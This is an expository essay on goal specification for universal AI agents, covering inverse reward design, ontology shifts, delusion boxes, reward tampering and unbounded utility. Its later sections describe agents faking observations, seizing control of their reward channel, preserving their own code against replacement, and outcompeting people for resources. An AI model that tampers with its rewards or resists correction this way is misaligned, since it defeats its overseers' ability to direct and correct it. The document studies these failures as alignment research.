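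A goal written in the terms of a model works well while the model is right. Suppose the greenhouse agent's model has one variable for the temperature and another for the thermometer reading, and its utility depends on the first. The agent would then expect to gain nothing by holding a match under the thermometer, because its model predicts that the reading would rise but the greenhouse would stay cold. The designers can also check the goal, since they wrote the model and know what each state stands for.

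Expected-utility theory does not guarantee that connection between states and the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that Savage's theorem lets us fit beliefs and a utility function over states to the behaviour of any agent that meets his axioms. The fit does not show what the agent has learned about how its environment works.

An agent can maximise expected utility without error and still act against its designers' wishes. Its utility function may give the wrong value to a state that its model describes correctly, or the agent may adopt a better model in which the function no longer has a clear meaning.

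### Lava in the test environment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) attributes many wrong objectives to what designers leave out. They write "perform task X" when they mean "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints". If they realise that a vase might be in the robot's path, they can add a penalty for breaking it, but they will not think of everything the robot could damage.

The standard example comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She chooses a reward function that produces this behaviour on a map of dirt and grass. The robot then has to cross a map that also contains lava, which Alice never considered.

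Suppose reaching the target adds 10 points and each square crossed subtracts 1. The direct route crosses four squares, two of them lava, and a detour around the lava crosses eight. Alice's function gives lava no special value, so the direct route scores 6 and the detour scores 2. A robot that maximises the function as written therefore drives through the lava.

The robot need not have made any mistake in prediction. It may know exactly where the lava is and what lava does to robots. A universal agent with the same utility function would predict at least as well in the long run and take the same route.

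Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a general version of the problem for trained agents. They call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. If a training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong function elsewhere. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows that a remedy must either give the method another basis on which to select among these agents or add training situations in which the two functions have different optimal policies.

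*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes the second approach, training the agent on the situations where it falls furthest short of the best possible result. As long as the agent ignores the true goal, these will include situations where the proxy and the true goal diverge. The method can only select situations that the designers' training environment can generate, so it would help Alice only if her map generator sometimes produced lava.

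Researchers call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability does not determine whether the agent's final policy is harmful, let alone catastrophic.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the extreme case, in which the agent knows the true environment and optimises a proxy perfectly, and compare it with an agent that knows nothing. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot with an equally arbitrary reward function would rearrange the world to suit it. Marklund et al. prove that, under certain conditions, avoiding such outcomes requires designers to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting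 the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and gives valuable results.

The theorem assumes that almost all outcomes are nearly worthless to the designers and that most goals lead a powerful optimiser to one of these outcomes. If both assumptions hold, better prediction, which is the universal agent's main advantage over the rational agent, makes a goal failure worse.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

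Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. They assume that she was likely to choose a function if it led to good behaviour, by her own standards, on the map she had in mind. Each reward function is a list of weights $w$ on features of the robot's path, such as the number of grass squares. If $w^*$ are Alice's true weights and $\tilde w$ are the ones she wrote down, then

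$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbf E[\,w^*\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of the path $\xi$ that the robot would take on the design map if it followed $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

No path on the design map crosses lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on the formula. The robot learns that Alice prefers dirt to grass, but its beliefs about lava stay as they were in its prior. If it began by thinking that a lava square was equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, it still thinks so.

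This uncertainty does not make an expected-utility maximiser cautious. The average of the three values is 0, so the robot expects 6 from the direct route, as before, and drives into the lava. In general, as an appendix to the paper points out, maximising expected reward under uncertainty about the reward is the same as maximising the average reward function. An expected-utility maximiser would take the detour only if its prior already leaned towards lava being bad.

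The robots in the experiments therefore planned for the worst reward function among a sample of likely ones. Under that rule, the direct route is worth −14 and the detour is worth 2, so the robot avoids the lava. It treats everything unfamiliar alike, so it would also avoid squares worth 10 each, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would avoid a giant pot of gold.

### What the experiments measured

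The design maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, with dirt and grass in about the same proportions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared a robot using their method with one that took the stated reward literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. In a second version, it had two sensors that always agreed on the design map. On the test map, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot sometimes headed for the lava, while the robot using the new method went to a target that registered as the target on both sensors. The robot using the new method reliably avoided lava in both versions.

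The harder versions had no lava feature. Each square produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on its terrain, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The results were about as good as in the simple versions when the reward was a linear function of the raw numbers, but all the methods did much worse when it depended on a classifier that sorted every square into one of the three known terrains.

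The classifier version mixes two kinds of failure. A robot may mistake lava for the target, which a better model of its surroundings could correct, or it may recognise lava but have no reason to avoid it, which is not a recognition error. The experiments also used small grid worlds and simulated designers, so they are evidence that the method can work but provide little evidence about how real designers go wrong.

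### The class of possible rewards

Like any Bayesian inference, this one can only find a reward function that has some weight in its prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a case where the robot describes terrain by the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour, and considers only linear reward functions.

Suppose the target is pure yellow, grass pure green and lava pure red. On a screen, yellow is red plus green, so a linear function must value yellow at the sum of its values for red and green. If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava must be worth 1.2, which is more than the target. Every function in the class that ranks the target above grass gives lava a positive value, so planning for the worst of these functions would not keep the robot out of the lava.

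Designers can enlarge the class of reward functions that the robot considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward need not belong to the set from which the designer picks a proxy, so Alice could write a simple function while the robot considers more complicated ones. If each colour had its own weight, for example, lava could have any value. But the design map gives no evidence for choosing among these values, so the robot must again rely on its prior.

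A larger class therefore helps less here than in prediction, where further symbols eliminate the wrong hypotheses. The robot would learn a great deal about lava by driving over it, but nothing about whether Alice minds. To learn that, it would need evidence that depends on her wishes, such as her answer to a question.

### When the model is replaced

So far the robot's model has stayed the same. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its model with a better one. The agent's goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. That goal has no obvious meaning in a quantum model whose basic objects don't include atoms. Replacing the model in which a goal was defined is called an ontology shift.

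In De Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere.

The corridor actually has five squares. When the agent starts at the left end and moves right three times, it expects to see the right end, but it sees neither end. The four-square model gave this observation probability zero, so the agent can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs. Replacing the model with a five-square one fixes the agent's predictions, but its utility function is still defined in terms of four squares.

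De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones. The map may be probabilistic, so that a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The new state's utility is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A second map $\psi$ goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc wants each model to be able to imitate the other. Translating a state into the other model, predicting there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the original model.

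Let $T^x$ be a model's table of probabilities for the next state after action $x$, and let $A$ be its table of probabilities for what the agent sees in each state. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the maps should minimise

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences for the separate states.

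In the best solution that de Blanc's program found, the end squares of the new model correspond to the end squares of the old one, and the new middle square is split between two old squares. The table gives the resulting utilities for the original goal and for another goal, standing on old square 3.

| New square | Old square | Utility, goal "right end" | Utility, goal "old square 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
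| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method minimises the total error, but the fit is still approximate because a model with four squares cannot exactly match one with five. For example, moving right from new square 2 leads to new square 3. The corresponding move in the old model leads from old square 2 to old square 3, which $\psi$ translates as new square 4 with probability 0.715 and new square 3 with probability 0.283.

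### Where the map is not unique

For the original goal the answer looks correct, since the agent goes to the right end. But old square 4 was also "three steps from the left end", a description that now fits new square 4. De Blanc admits that this reading is just about plausible. Treating old square 4 as the right end fits the sensors better, because they respond to the ends.

The sensors do not help match old square 3 to a new square. Old square 3 was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. If the designers chose it because a power socket was two steps from the left, the agent should now stand on new square 3, but the method sends the agent to new square 4. Both models may describe the agent's movement well, but neither contains the designers' reason for choosing the square.

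De Blanc's program also started from random maps and found several local optima in ten runs, so the answer can depend on where the search begins. A faster computer could fix this, but not cases in which two maps are equally good. Suppose a sealed box holds either a diamond or a glass copy, no action changes which, and the agent can never tell them apart. The agent's utility is 1 if the box holds the diamond. A new model also has two permanent states that look the same. Either way of matching the old states to the new ones gets a perfect score under de Blanc's criterion, but the two ways give opposite utilities.

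*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that the problem is a family of problems of varying difficulty, many of them about how finely a model divides the world. In an easy case, the new model only cuts each old square in half, so each half can inherit the utility of the square it came from. Even then, one half of the last square may turn out to contain a pit, which the inherited utility function doesn't account for, just as Alice's didn't account for lava.

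*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which a translation must exist between two models that predict the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable in one model must be a function of the hidden variables in any such rival if it explains all the dependence between two parts of the world and an agent can work it out from either part alone. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium roughly satisfies both conditions, because a small region is enough to measure it and, once it is known, distant regions provide no further information about each other. An agent could therefore keep a goal about temperature even if it adopted a model without atoms.

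The guarantee also holds approximately. If a coin of unknown bias is tossed 1,000 times and then another 1,000, one can nearly always tell from the second batch which side came up more often in the first, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining. Any model that fully explains why the batches resemble each other must then determine that majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

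Such variables do not always exist. The contents of the sealed box do not qualify, because nothing the agent observes reveals them. The theorem also requires the two models to agree about the observations in question, but an agent often changes its model because the old one predicted them wrongly, as in the corridor. Finally, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but does not construct it.

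Another approach avoids defining utility at the most basic level. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues that utility does not have to be a function of complete worlds. An agent could keep its goal in large-scale terms, such as "the greenhouse is warm", and use new physics only to predict what will happen in those terms. The agent then does not have to value every quantum state, but it must still know which ones count as a warm greenhouse.

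Some cases may have no right answer. In a discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification*, one side argues that a safety guarantee makes no sense unless there is a fact about what counts as a diamond. The other would leave some cases open, such as a diamond that someone has taken apart and reassembled molecule by molecule. An expected-utility maximiser cannot easily leave a case open, because it needs a number for every outcome it compares.

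### Specifications that look for a match

De Blanc starts from two finished models, whereas Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) deals with an agent whose designers don't know what model it will learn. The designers write the goal as a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy". The agent learns a model, searches it for a structure that fits the specification, and computes utility from that structure. Hibbard wanted to prevent agents from tampering with their own observations, which is a problem when goals are defined on percepts.

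In his first example the environment has three hidden variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each 0 or 1. In every round the new $r$ is the old $s$ and the new $v$ is the old $r$. The new $s$ is 1 if the old $r$ and $v$ differed and 0 if they were equal, but this result is flipped 1 per cent of the time. The agent sees $s$ and $v$. It earns 1 whenever its action equals "the environment variable that is not observed".

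Once the agent has learned the rules, only $r$ fits the description. The agent can match $r$ every time, because $r$ is always the $s$ it saw in the previous round. It could overwrite its own observations, but it doesn't, because it would then lose track of $r$ and its score would drift towards one half.

The description might also match nothing in the agent's learned model, or several things. If the model had two unobserved variables, the agent could not tell which one the designers meant. Hibbard says that an agent that finds no match may fail, or may keep learning in case one turns up. He concludes that the approach cannot work in arbitrary environments, though he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that match what they intend.

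A match can also change later, as the agent updates its model. Hibbard proves that, under some assumptions, his agent would never choose to alter its utility function. But after each update the same words may pick out a different structure in the model, and the proof does not rule this out. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard has the agent regularly redefine its utility function, because he considers this less dangerous than having an AI serve values that people no longer hold.

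### Would a wider hypothesis class help?

A wider class can help if its designers understand every hypothesis in it. In the corridor, they could have included every length from 3 to 100 squares and set the utility to 1 on the last square of each. Finding a fifth square would then be an ordinary observation that required no new model or translation of the goal. De Blanc similarly suggests that designers translate the goal for a family of models before they switch the agent on.

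The universal agent never has to look outside its class for a better model of a computable world. But many programs in the class predict the same percepts through different internal workings, and a goal about states must be interpreted in each one.

Hibbard's example has a simple pair of this kind. We can replace $r$ with a variable $w$ that is always its opposite, and adjust the rules to fit. The new model gives the same probabilities for everything the agent can see, but its unobserved variable is $w$, so an agent that uses this model will always choose the opposite action and score 0 by the original standard. The new model needs two extra negations, which should make it longer and less probable in Hibbard's language, but it could be shorter in another language, much as "grue" can be simpler than "green".

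No observation can change the odds between these two models. How the choice of language weights the two therefore doesn't affect prediction, but it permanently determines what the agent does if its goal is defined on the unobserved variable.

The article *Ontology identification problem* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, separates two difficulties in giving an agent the goal of producing as much diamond as possible. The designers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, since protons and quarks may have further parts. Or they may know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's model. Better prediction can help with the first difficulty, because the agent may discover the physics that the designers lacked. It does not solve the second, because a program that predicts the agent's percepts perfectly may contain nothing that a person would recognise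 as a carbon atom.

This difficulty would remain even if the designers could extract the agent's knowledge. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem that any agent able to pursue a large enough range of goals must have a policy from which an algorithm can recover accurate predictions about its environment. The theorem does not guarantee that the recovered model uses variables in which the designers could write their goal.

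## Goals a universal agent can be given

AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, which need not contain the same objects. One might simulate a greenhouse atom by atom, another might track a few average temperatures, and another might only extrapolate from past readings. But every program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts, so a utility function that works with every hypothesis without modification must be a function of actions and percepts. AIXI's goal never refers to the inside of a program, so its designers do not have to find objects such as carbon atoms there.

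Hutter's sum of rewards is a very simple function of this kind. The process that produces the reward is part of the environment, so the agent has to learn it just as it learns everything else. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as starting out uncertain about both the environment and the reward function, and as giving more weight to simpler reward functions.

Suppose the designers give the greenhouse agent a reward of 1 per round when the thermometer reads 22 degrees, minus a penalty for fuel. The penalty is 0.2 per round for the heater and 0.01 for a small flame under the thermometer. A rational agent whose models connect the reading only with the heater receives 0.8 per round and keeps the plants warm. A universal agent that has learned that a flame also raises the reading uses the flame, receives 0.99 and lets the plants freeze. Its more accurate predictions lead to a worse result for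 the designers, even though both agents maximise the same utility function.

AIXI is optimal only with respect to the rewards it receives, not what those rewards are meant to track, so better prediction doesn't by itself bring better alignment. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc says that defining utility over percepts is perhaps the most questionable assumption in his paper. He compares it to assuming that a person cares about their perception of their family and friends rather than the people themselves.

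### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study a general version of the flame under the thermometer. Their delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the environment, which they call the inner environment. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action, which goes to the inner environment, with a program $d$, which goes to the box. When the inner environment sends an observation $o$, the agent receives $d(o)$. At first the box passes observations on unchanged. Nobody tells the agent about the box, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to believe the box probably exists. They consider four universal agents with different utility functions.

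The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which is part of what it observes, so it programs the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that there is a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is one and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if the agent would earn perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

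$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r},$$

which is two thirds if $\bar r$ is 0.5.

The goal-seeking agent receives a utility of 1, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with each round of delay. Suppose reaching the goal honestly takes ten rounds, but a sequence of three observations would count as success. Faking those observations saves seven rounds, so the agent prefers the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$ (less than 1 per cent).

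The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to output something trivial, such as endless zeros, which it can then predict easily.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, so it looks for observations it considers improbable. The box cannot provide many such observations, because the agent wrote the program that produces them. Ring and Orseau argue that a version of this agent that fully knows the consequences of its actions would not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present all these results as arguments rather than rigorous proofs.

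The reinforcement-learning agent only has to falsify its reward, so it can still observe the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and can no longer do so. This difference matters in Ring and Orseau's second set-up, where the inner environment contains the agent's code and can overwrite it.

Suppose the agent's code can be replaced only by a simpleton that always takes the same action and sets the box's output to 0. An informed reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward of 1 in every round in which its code is intact, and 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. It therefore has the same utility as an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code, so the two behave identically, and the task the reward originally stood for no longer affects what the agent does.

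The prediction-seeking agent also has to survive, but it risks a wrong prediction whenever it looks out for threats. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then turn to the box. The knowledge-seeking agent must survive to learn, but survival alone gives it no utility.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as designed. However, this shows only that the agent pursues its utility function in the real world, and few designers want an agent to seek knowledge regardless of the harm. Such an agent in charge of a greenhouse might vary the temperature to find out which temperatures kill the plants.

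### Two hypotheses about reward

Ring and Orseau give their agents a means of deception. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for one itself, even if its designers could judge its work perfectly.

Cohen introduces the argument with a thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as a reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far:

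- *Display*: the reward is the number on the magic box.
- *Camera*: the reward is the number that the camera sees.

The two numbers have always been equal, so past data cannot change the odds between the hypotheses. They disagree about what would happen if the agent held a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The case for expecting the agent to try something like this, and to go on to take control of its reward, rests on six premises:

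1. The agent plans over a long period in an environment that it has to learn about. A chess program that already has the rules is not in this position.
2. It is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses, so *Camera* will occur to it.
3. Its prior does not strongly favour *Display*.
4. A test is cheap under both hypotheses, and the agent understands what it would gain from the answer.
5. The agent has a rich enough choice of actions that some plan would give it lasting control of the reward.
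6. If people try to stop it and it is possible for the agent to win, a sufficiently advanced agent probably will.

The fourth premise is easy to satisfy. Suppose the display shows 0.6, the agent gives *Camera* a probability of only 0.1, and it would lose 0.1 points by neglecting its work to run the test. If *Camera* is true, the agent can gain 0.4 points per round from then on. With 1,000 rounds left, the expected gain is about 40 points. The agent therefore runs the test, which succeeds because the reward comes through the camera.

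The designers can't prevent this by choosing their rewards more carefully. Whatever they reward, the agent learns of it only because something sends the reward, so every observation the agent could make fits the hypothesis that the sending itself pleased them. Adding a second camera would only mean that the agent had to deceive both.

Even if the agent controlled the camera, it would have reason to do more. If it had a million rounds left and thought there was a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody would soon take the card away, it could gain up to 1,000 points by preventing this. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, and leave none for growing food.

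AIXI satisfies the second premise by construction, since *Camera* is a program. Whether it satisfies the third depends on the universal machine, and a dogmatic prior could stop it from ever running the test. A rational agent whose class contains *Display* but not *Camera* would have no reason to try the card, so it would keep improving the world, at least until something accidentally blocked the camera and its model failed.

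Cohen and his co-authors discuss several designs that might avoid the problem, but have concerns about all of them. One is a myopic agent, which maximises only its next few rewards and so would gain little from a long effort to control its rewards.

### An assistance game instead

In the discussion of AIXI Labs's announcement, the commenter who described reward as a signal of intent makes the same objection to this argument. Agents that maximise the reward they receive will end up seizing it, but the commenter finds this unsurprising because the problem these agents solve never required the reward to communicate anything.

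In the assistance game that the commenter prefers, the agent's score is the value of the outcome under the person's utility function $\theta$, and the person's signals matter only as evidence about $\theta$. This removes the obvious motive for holding up the card. An agent that writes the 1 itself gains nothing and loses a source of information, because it will see a 1 whatever $\theta$ is. The signal is then equally likely under every candidate $\theta$, so it doesn't change the agent's beliefs.

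Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem also arises in assistance games. The agent still learns about $\theta$ through physical equipment, and it may conclude that the person values something about the signals themselves.

The commenter replies that it is strange to take the agent's ability to learn to its theoretical limit while keeping the person's signals as crude as possible, as Cohen and colleagues do. The commenter adds that people still learn what others want, even though they know their observations pass through physical equipment. The argument for the opposite conclusion relies on ranking hypotheses about $\theta$ by a rough analogy with AIXI, but AIXI is not a solution to an assistance game.

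In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth criticises assistance games for treating the person and the agent as basic parts of the model. In practice, the agent might receive its signals through a terminal, and what utility function a physical terminal would have is an open problem.

The commenter's objection limits the argument of Cohen and colleagues, which is strongest for agents that maximise the reward they receive. But it doesn't supply a universal agent for assistance games. Such an agent would need a prior over $\theta$. If $\theta$ is a function of percepts, some candidates will again assign higher utility to holding up the card. If it is a function of the world, the agent has to locate the person, and whatever the person cares about, inside arbitrary programs. People may succeed at this because they begin with a good idea of what other people are like, which Solomonoff's prior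 does not provide.

### A mistaken belief that looks like a mistaken goal

Another commenter on Wyeth's post objects that AIXI can't represent one of the main worries about trained systems, that training may give them the wrong goal. AIXI's goal is part of its definition, so it can't be instilled wrongly.

Wyeth answers that AIXI's beliefs can produce a similar failure. AIXI has to learn how its reward arises, and a malign hypothesis with too much prior weight could leave it permanently convinced of a deranged explanation of that reward. It would still maximise expected reward, but its behaviour might look a lot like goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but that its designers did not intend.

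For example, suppose a person rewards the greenhouse agent for healthy plants, but the agent has a dogmatic prior under which opening the vents would end all reward. In winter the agent keeps the vents shut, and the plants do well. In summer the plants overheat and the reward falls to 0.3 per round, but the agent still keeps the vents shut because it expects no reward if it opens them. An observer might conclude that the agent had learned to value shut vents.

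If somebody else opened the vents and the reward rose, an agent with the mistaken belief might correct it, whereas an agent with the mistaken goal of keeping the vents shut would close them again. But neither agent would open them on its own, and Wyeth warns that the distinction between goals and beliefs can be fragile.

### Utilities over histories and programs

Wyeth and Hutter allow utility functions over whole histories. These cover knowledge-seeking agents as well as reward maximisers, and could let users specify the agent's goal. For example, the designers of the greenhouse agent could assign zero utility to any history in which the agent seems to tamper with the thermometer. But the function still depends only on actions and percepts, so the agent would benefit from any method of tampering that the designers did not describe.

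The designers could instead let utility depend on the program that generates the percepts. In AIXI's formula, one can move the rewards inside the sum over programs and replace them with a bounded function $U$ of the program and the actions:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}\,U(q,a_{1:m}).$$

If $U$ is computed from the greenhouse's temperature in $q$, the agent gains nothing by holding a flame under the thermometer. But the designers have to write a $U$ that finds the greenhouse in any program that contains one and gives a sensible value for any program that doesn't. The ontology shifts of the previous section raised this problem for one new model at a time, whereas here the designers would have to solve it for every program in advance.

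### Utility without an upper limit

Even when the designers know how to define utility, the universal prior restricts how large utility can be. De Blanc proved that if utility is a computable function of percepts with no upper limit, its expected value under a prior like Solomonoff's is infinite or undefined for every policy.

The guessing game provides a simple case. Let the utility of a sequence be the number of ones before the first 0, or zero if no 0 ever appears. The hypothesis "$n$ ones, then zeros" has weight of about $2^{-K(n)}$, so it contributes about $n\,2^{-K(n)}$ to the expected utility. If $n=2^k$, a program only needs to know $k$, which takes at most about $2\log_2 k$ bits plus a constant. The contribution is therefore at least a constant times

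$$\frac{2^k}{k^2},$$

which grows without limit. The sum contains infinitely many terms larger than 1, and no term is negative, so the expected utility is infinite. It is infinite whatever the agent does, since these hypotheses ignore its guesses.

Utility might grow much more slowly than this, for instance with the logarithm of the number of ones, so de Blanc's general proof needs faster-growing numbers. It has four steps:

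1. For any target $m$, a program can search through finite continuations of the agent's history until it finds one that guarantees a utility of at least $m$. The search must succeed because utility has no upper limit.
2. Any program that prints a number $m$ can therefore be part of an environment that reproduces the history so far and then delivers a utility of at least $m$, whatever the agent does. This adds only a fixed number of bits, $c$, to the program.
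3. Let $B(\ell)$ be the largest number that any program of at most $\ell$ bits prints before it stops. No computable function keeps up with $B$, because a short program could otherwise use that function to print a number larger than $B$ allows.
4. The environment built from the program that prints $B(\ell)$ has a weight of at least about $2^{-(\ell+c)}$. Since $B(\ell)$ exceeds $2^{\ell+c}$ for infinitely many $\ell$, its utility multiplied by its weight is at least 1 infinitely often.

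The expected-utility series therefore cannot converge to a finite value. More evidence does not make it converge, because environments of this kind fit any history the agent has seen, provided that its utility can still grow without limit. If utility also has no lower limit, the expected value is undefined. An agent that compares policies by expected utility then has no basis for choosing between them.

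A rational agent with four hypotheses, each with a finite expected utility, never has this problem, because it adds up only four finite numbers. De Blanc lists four ways out for the universal agent:

- *Use a bounded utility function.* This guarantees convergence, and de Blanc thinks it may be the simplest approach. The cost is that very large gains eventually count for little. If $n$ tomatoes are worth $n/(n+1000)$, going from one million to two million adds only about 0.0005.
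- *Use a smaller class of hypotheses.* The agent is then no longer universal.
- *Use an uncomputable utility function.* De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percepts, which has no upper limit but a finite expected value. Few designers would want it as a goal.
- *Let utility depend on something other than percepts.* The theorem then does not apply, and whether the expected value exists depends on the function.

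AIXI's usual goal avoids the problem because its rewards lie in a fixed range and it either discounts them or counts only finitely many. Wyeth and Hutter allow more general utilities but require them to be continuous. With finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous function on the space of histories is always bounded, so these utilities avoid the problem too.

### When the hypotheses stop predicting

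Wyeth and Hutter's two readings of a semimeasure's missing probability, as death or as ignorance, require different ways of calculating expected utility.

On the death reading, the designers give each broken-off history a utility of its own, and the agent takes an ordinary expectation. On the ignorance reading, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative utility $u$ is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db .$$

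For each level $b$, the integral counts only the probability that $\nu$ definitely assigns to a utility of at least $b$. Missing probability counts towards that level only if every possible continuation reaches it. The result equals the lowest expected utility among all complete probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to the next symbol being a 1 and 0.5 to it being a 0, with 0.2 missing. It can choose between a bet that pays 10 for a 1 and 4 for a 0, and a fixed payment of 6 when the next symbol appears. The table compares both readings with rescaling, in which the agent ignores the missing probability and scales up the other two so that they add to one.

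| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Value of the bet | Value of the fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with utility 0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Ignorance, with the Choquet integral | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Rescaling | 6.25 | 6.0 |

The Choquet agent takes the fixed payment because it assigns the missing 0.2 to the worse result of the bet. The other two agents take the bet. The values they assign to the options differ by a constant factor, since the chance of death is the same for both options.

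The Choquet value also depends on which rewards are possible in principle. In Wyeth and Hutter's earlier example, always choosing the risky action, which pays 2 but ends the interaction half the time, is worth 2/3 on the death reading, compared with 1 for safely taking 1 per round. But if 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst continuation still pays 1 per round. The Choquet agent therefore expects $1+2^{-t}$ in round $t$ from the risky action, which with their discounting adds up to

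$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\,(1+2^{-t})=\tfrac43 .$$

The risky action is now better. Its value would fall back to 2/3 if the designers added 0 to the list of possible rewards, even if they never gave that reward.

One advantage of the Choquet integral is that a program can approximate its value from below if it can do the same for the utility function and the probabilities. On the death reading, this is not always possible when rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest that a well-founded method of rescaling might be better.

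The death reading is more general in one respect, because it lets the designers assign a higher value to a history that breaks off than to any of its continuations. The Choquet integral never does this.

### Adding a constant to every reward

In most of reinforcement learning, adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best, because it raises the value of every policy equally. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this is no longer true if the missing probability represents death. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 for ever. Adding a constant changes the rewards of a living agent but not the reward of 0 after death.

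Suppose the guessing game has a button that ends the game, and the symbols come from a fair coin. With rewards of 0 and 1, the agent earns 0.5 per round on average by playing and 0 by pressing the button, so it never presses. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, playing earns −0.5 per round on average, but ending the game is still worth 0, so the agent presses the button at once. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are between 0 and 1, and seeks death when they are between −1 and 0.

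The size of the constant also matters. Suppose the agent has 100 rounds left, expects 0.5 points from each, and can earn an extra point by accepting a 0.1 per cent risk of ending the game. The risk lowers its expected total by 0.05 points, so the agent accepts. If the designers add 1,000 to every reward, the same risk lowers the expected total by about 100 points, and the agent declines. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes the range of rewards as, in a sense, a setting for the agent's drive to preserve itself.

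The reversal depends on interpreting missing probability as death. With rewards of −1 and 0, a Choquet agent would instead assume that pressing the button leads to −1 in every later round, which is worse than −0.5, so it would keep playing. Adding a constant to the rewards raises all its values equally, so its choices don't change. A rational agent whose hypotheses are all complete probability distributions has no missing probability, so its designers must represent the end of the game as a state with its own reward. If they shift that reward along with the others, the agent's choices stay the same.

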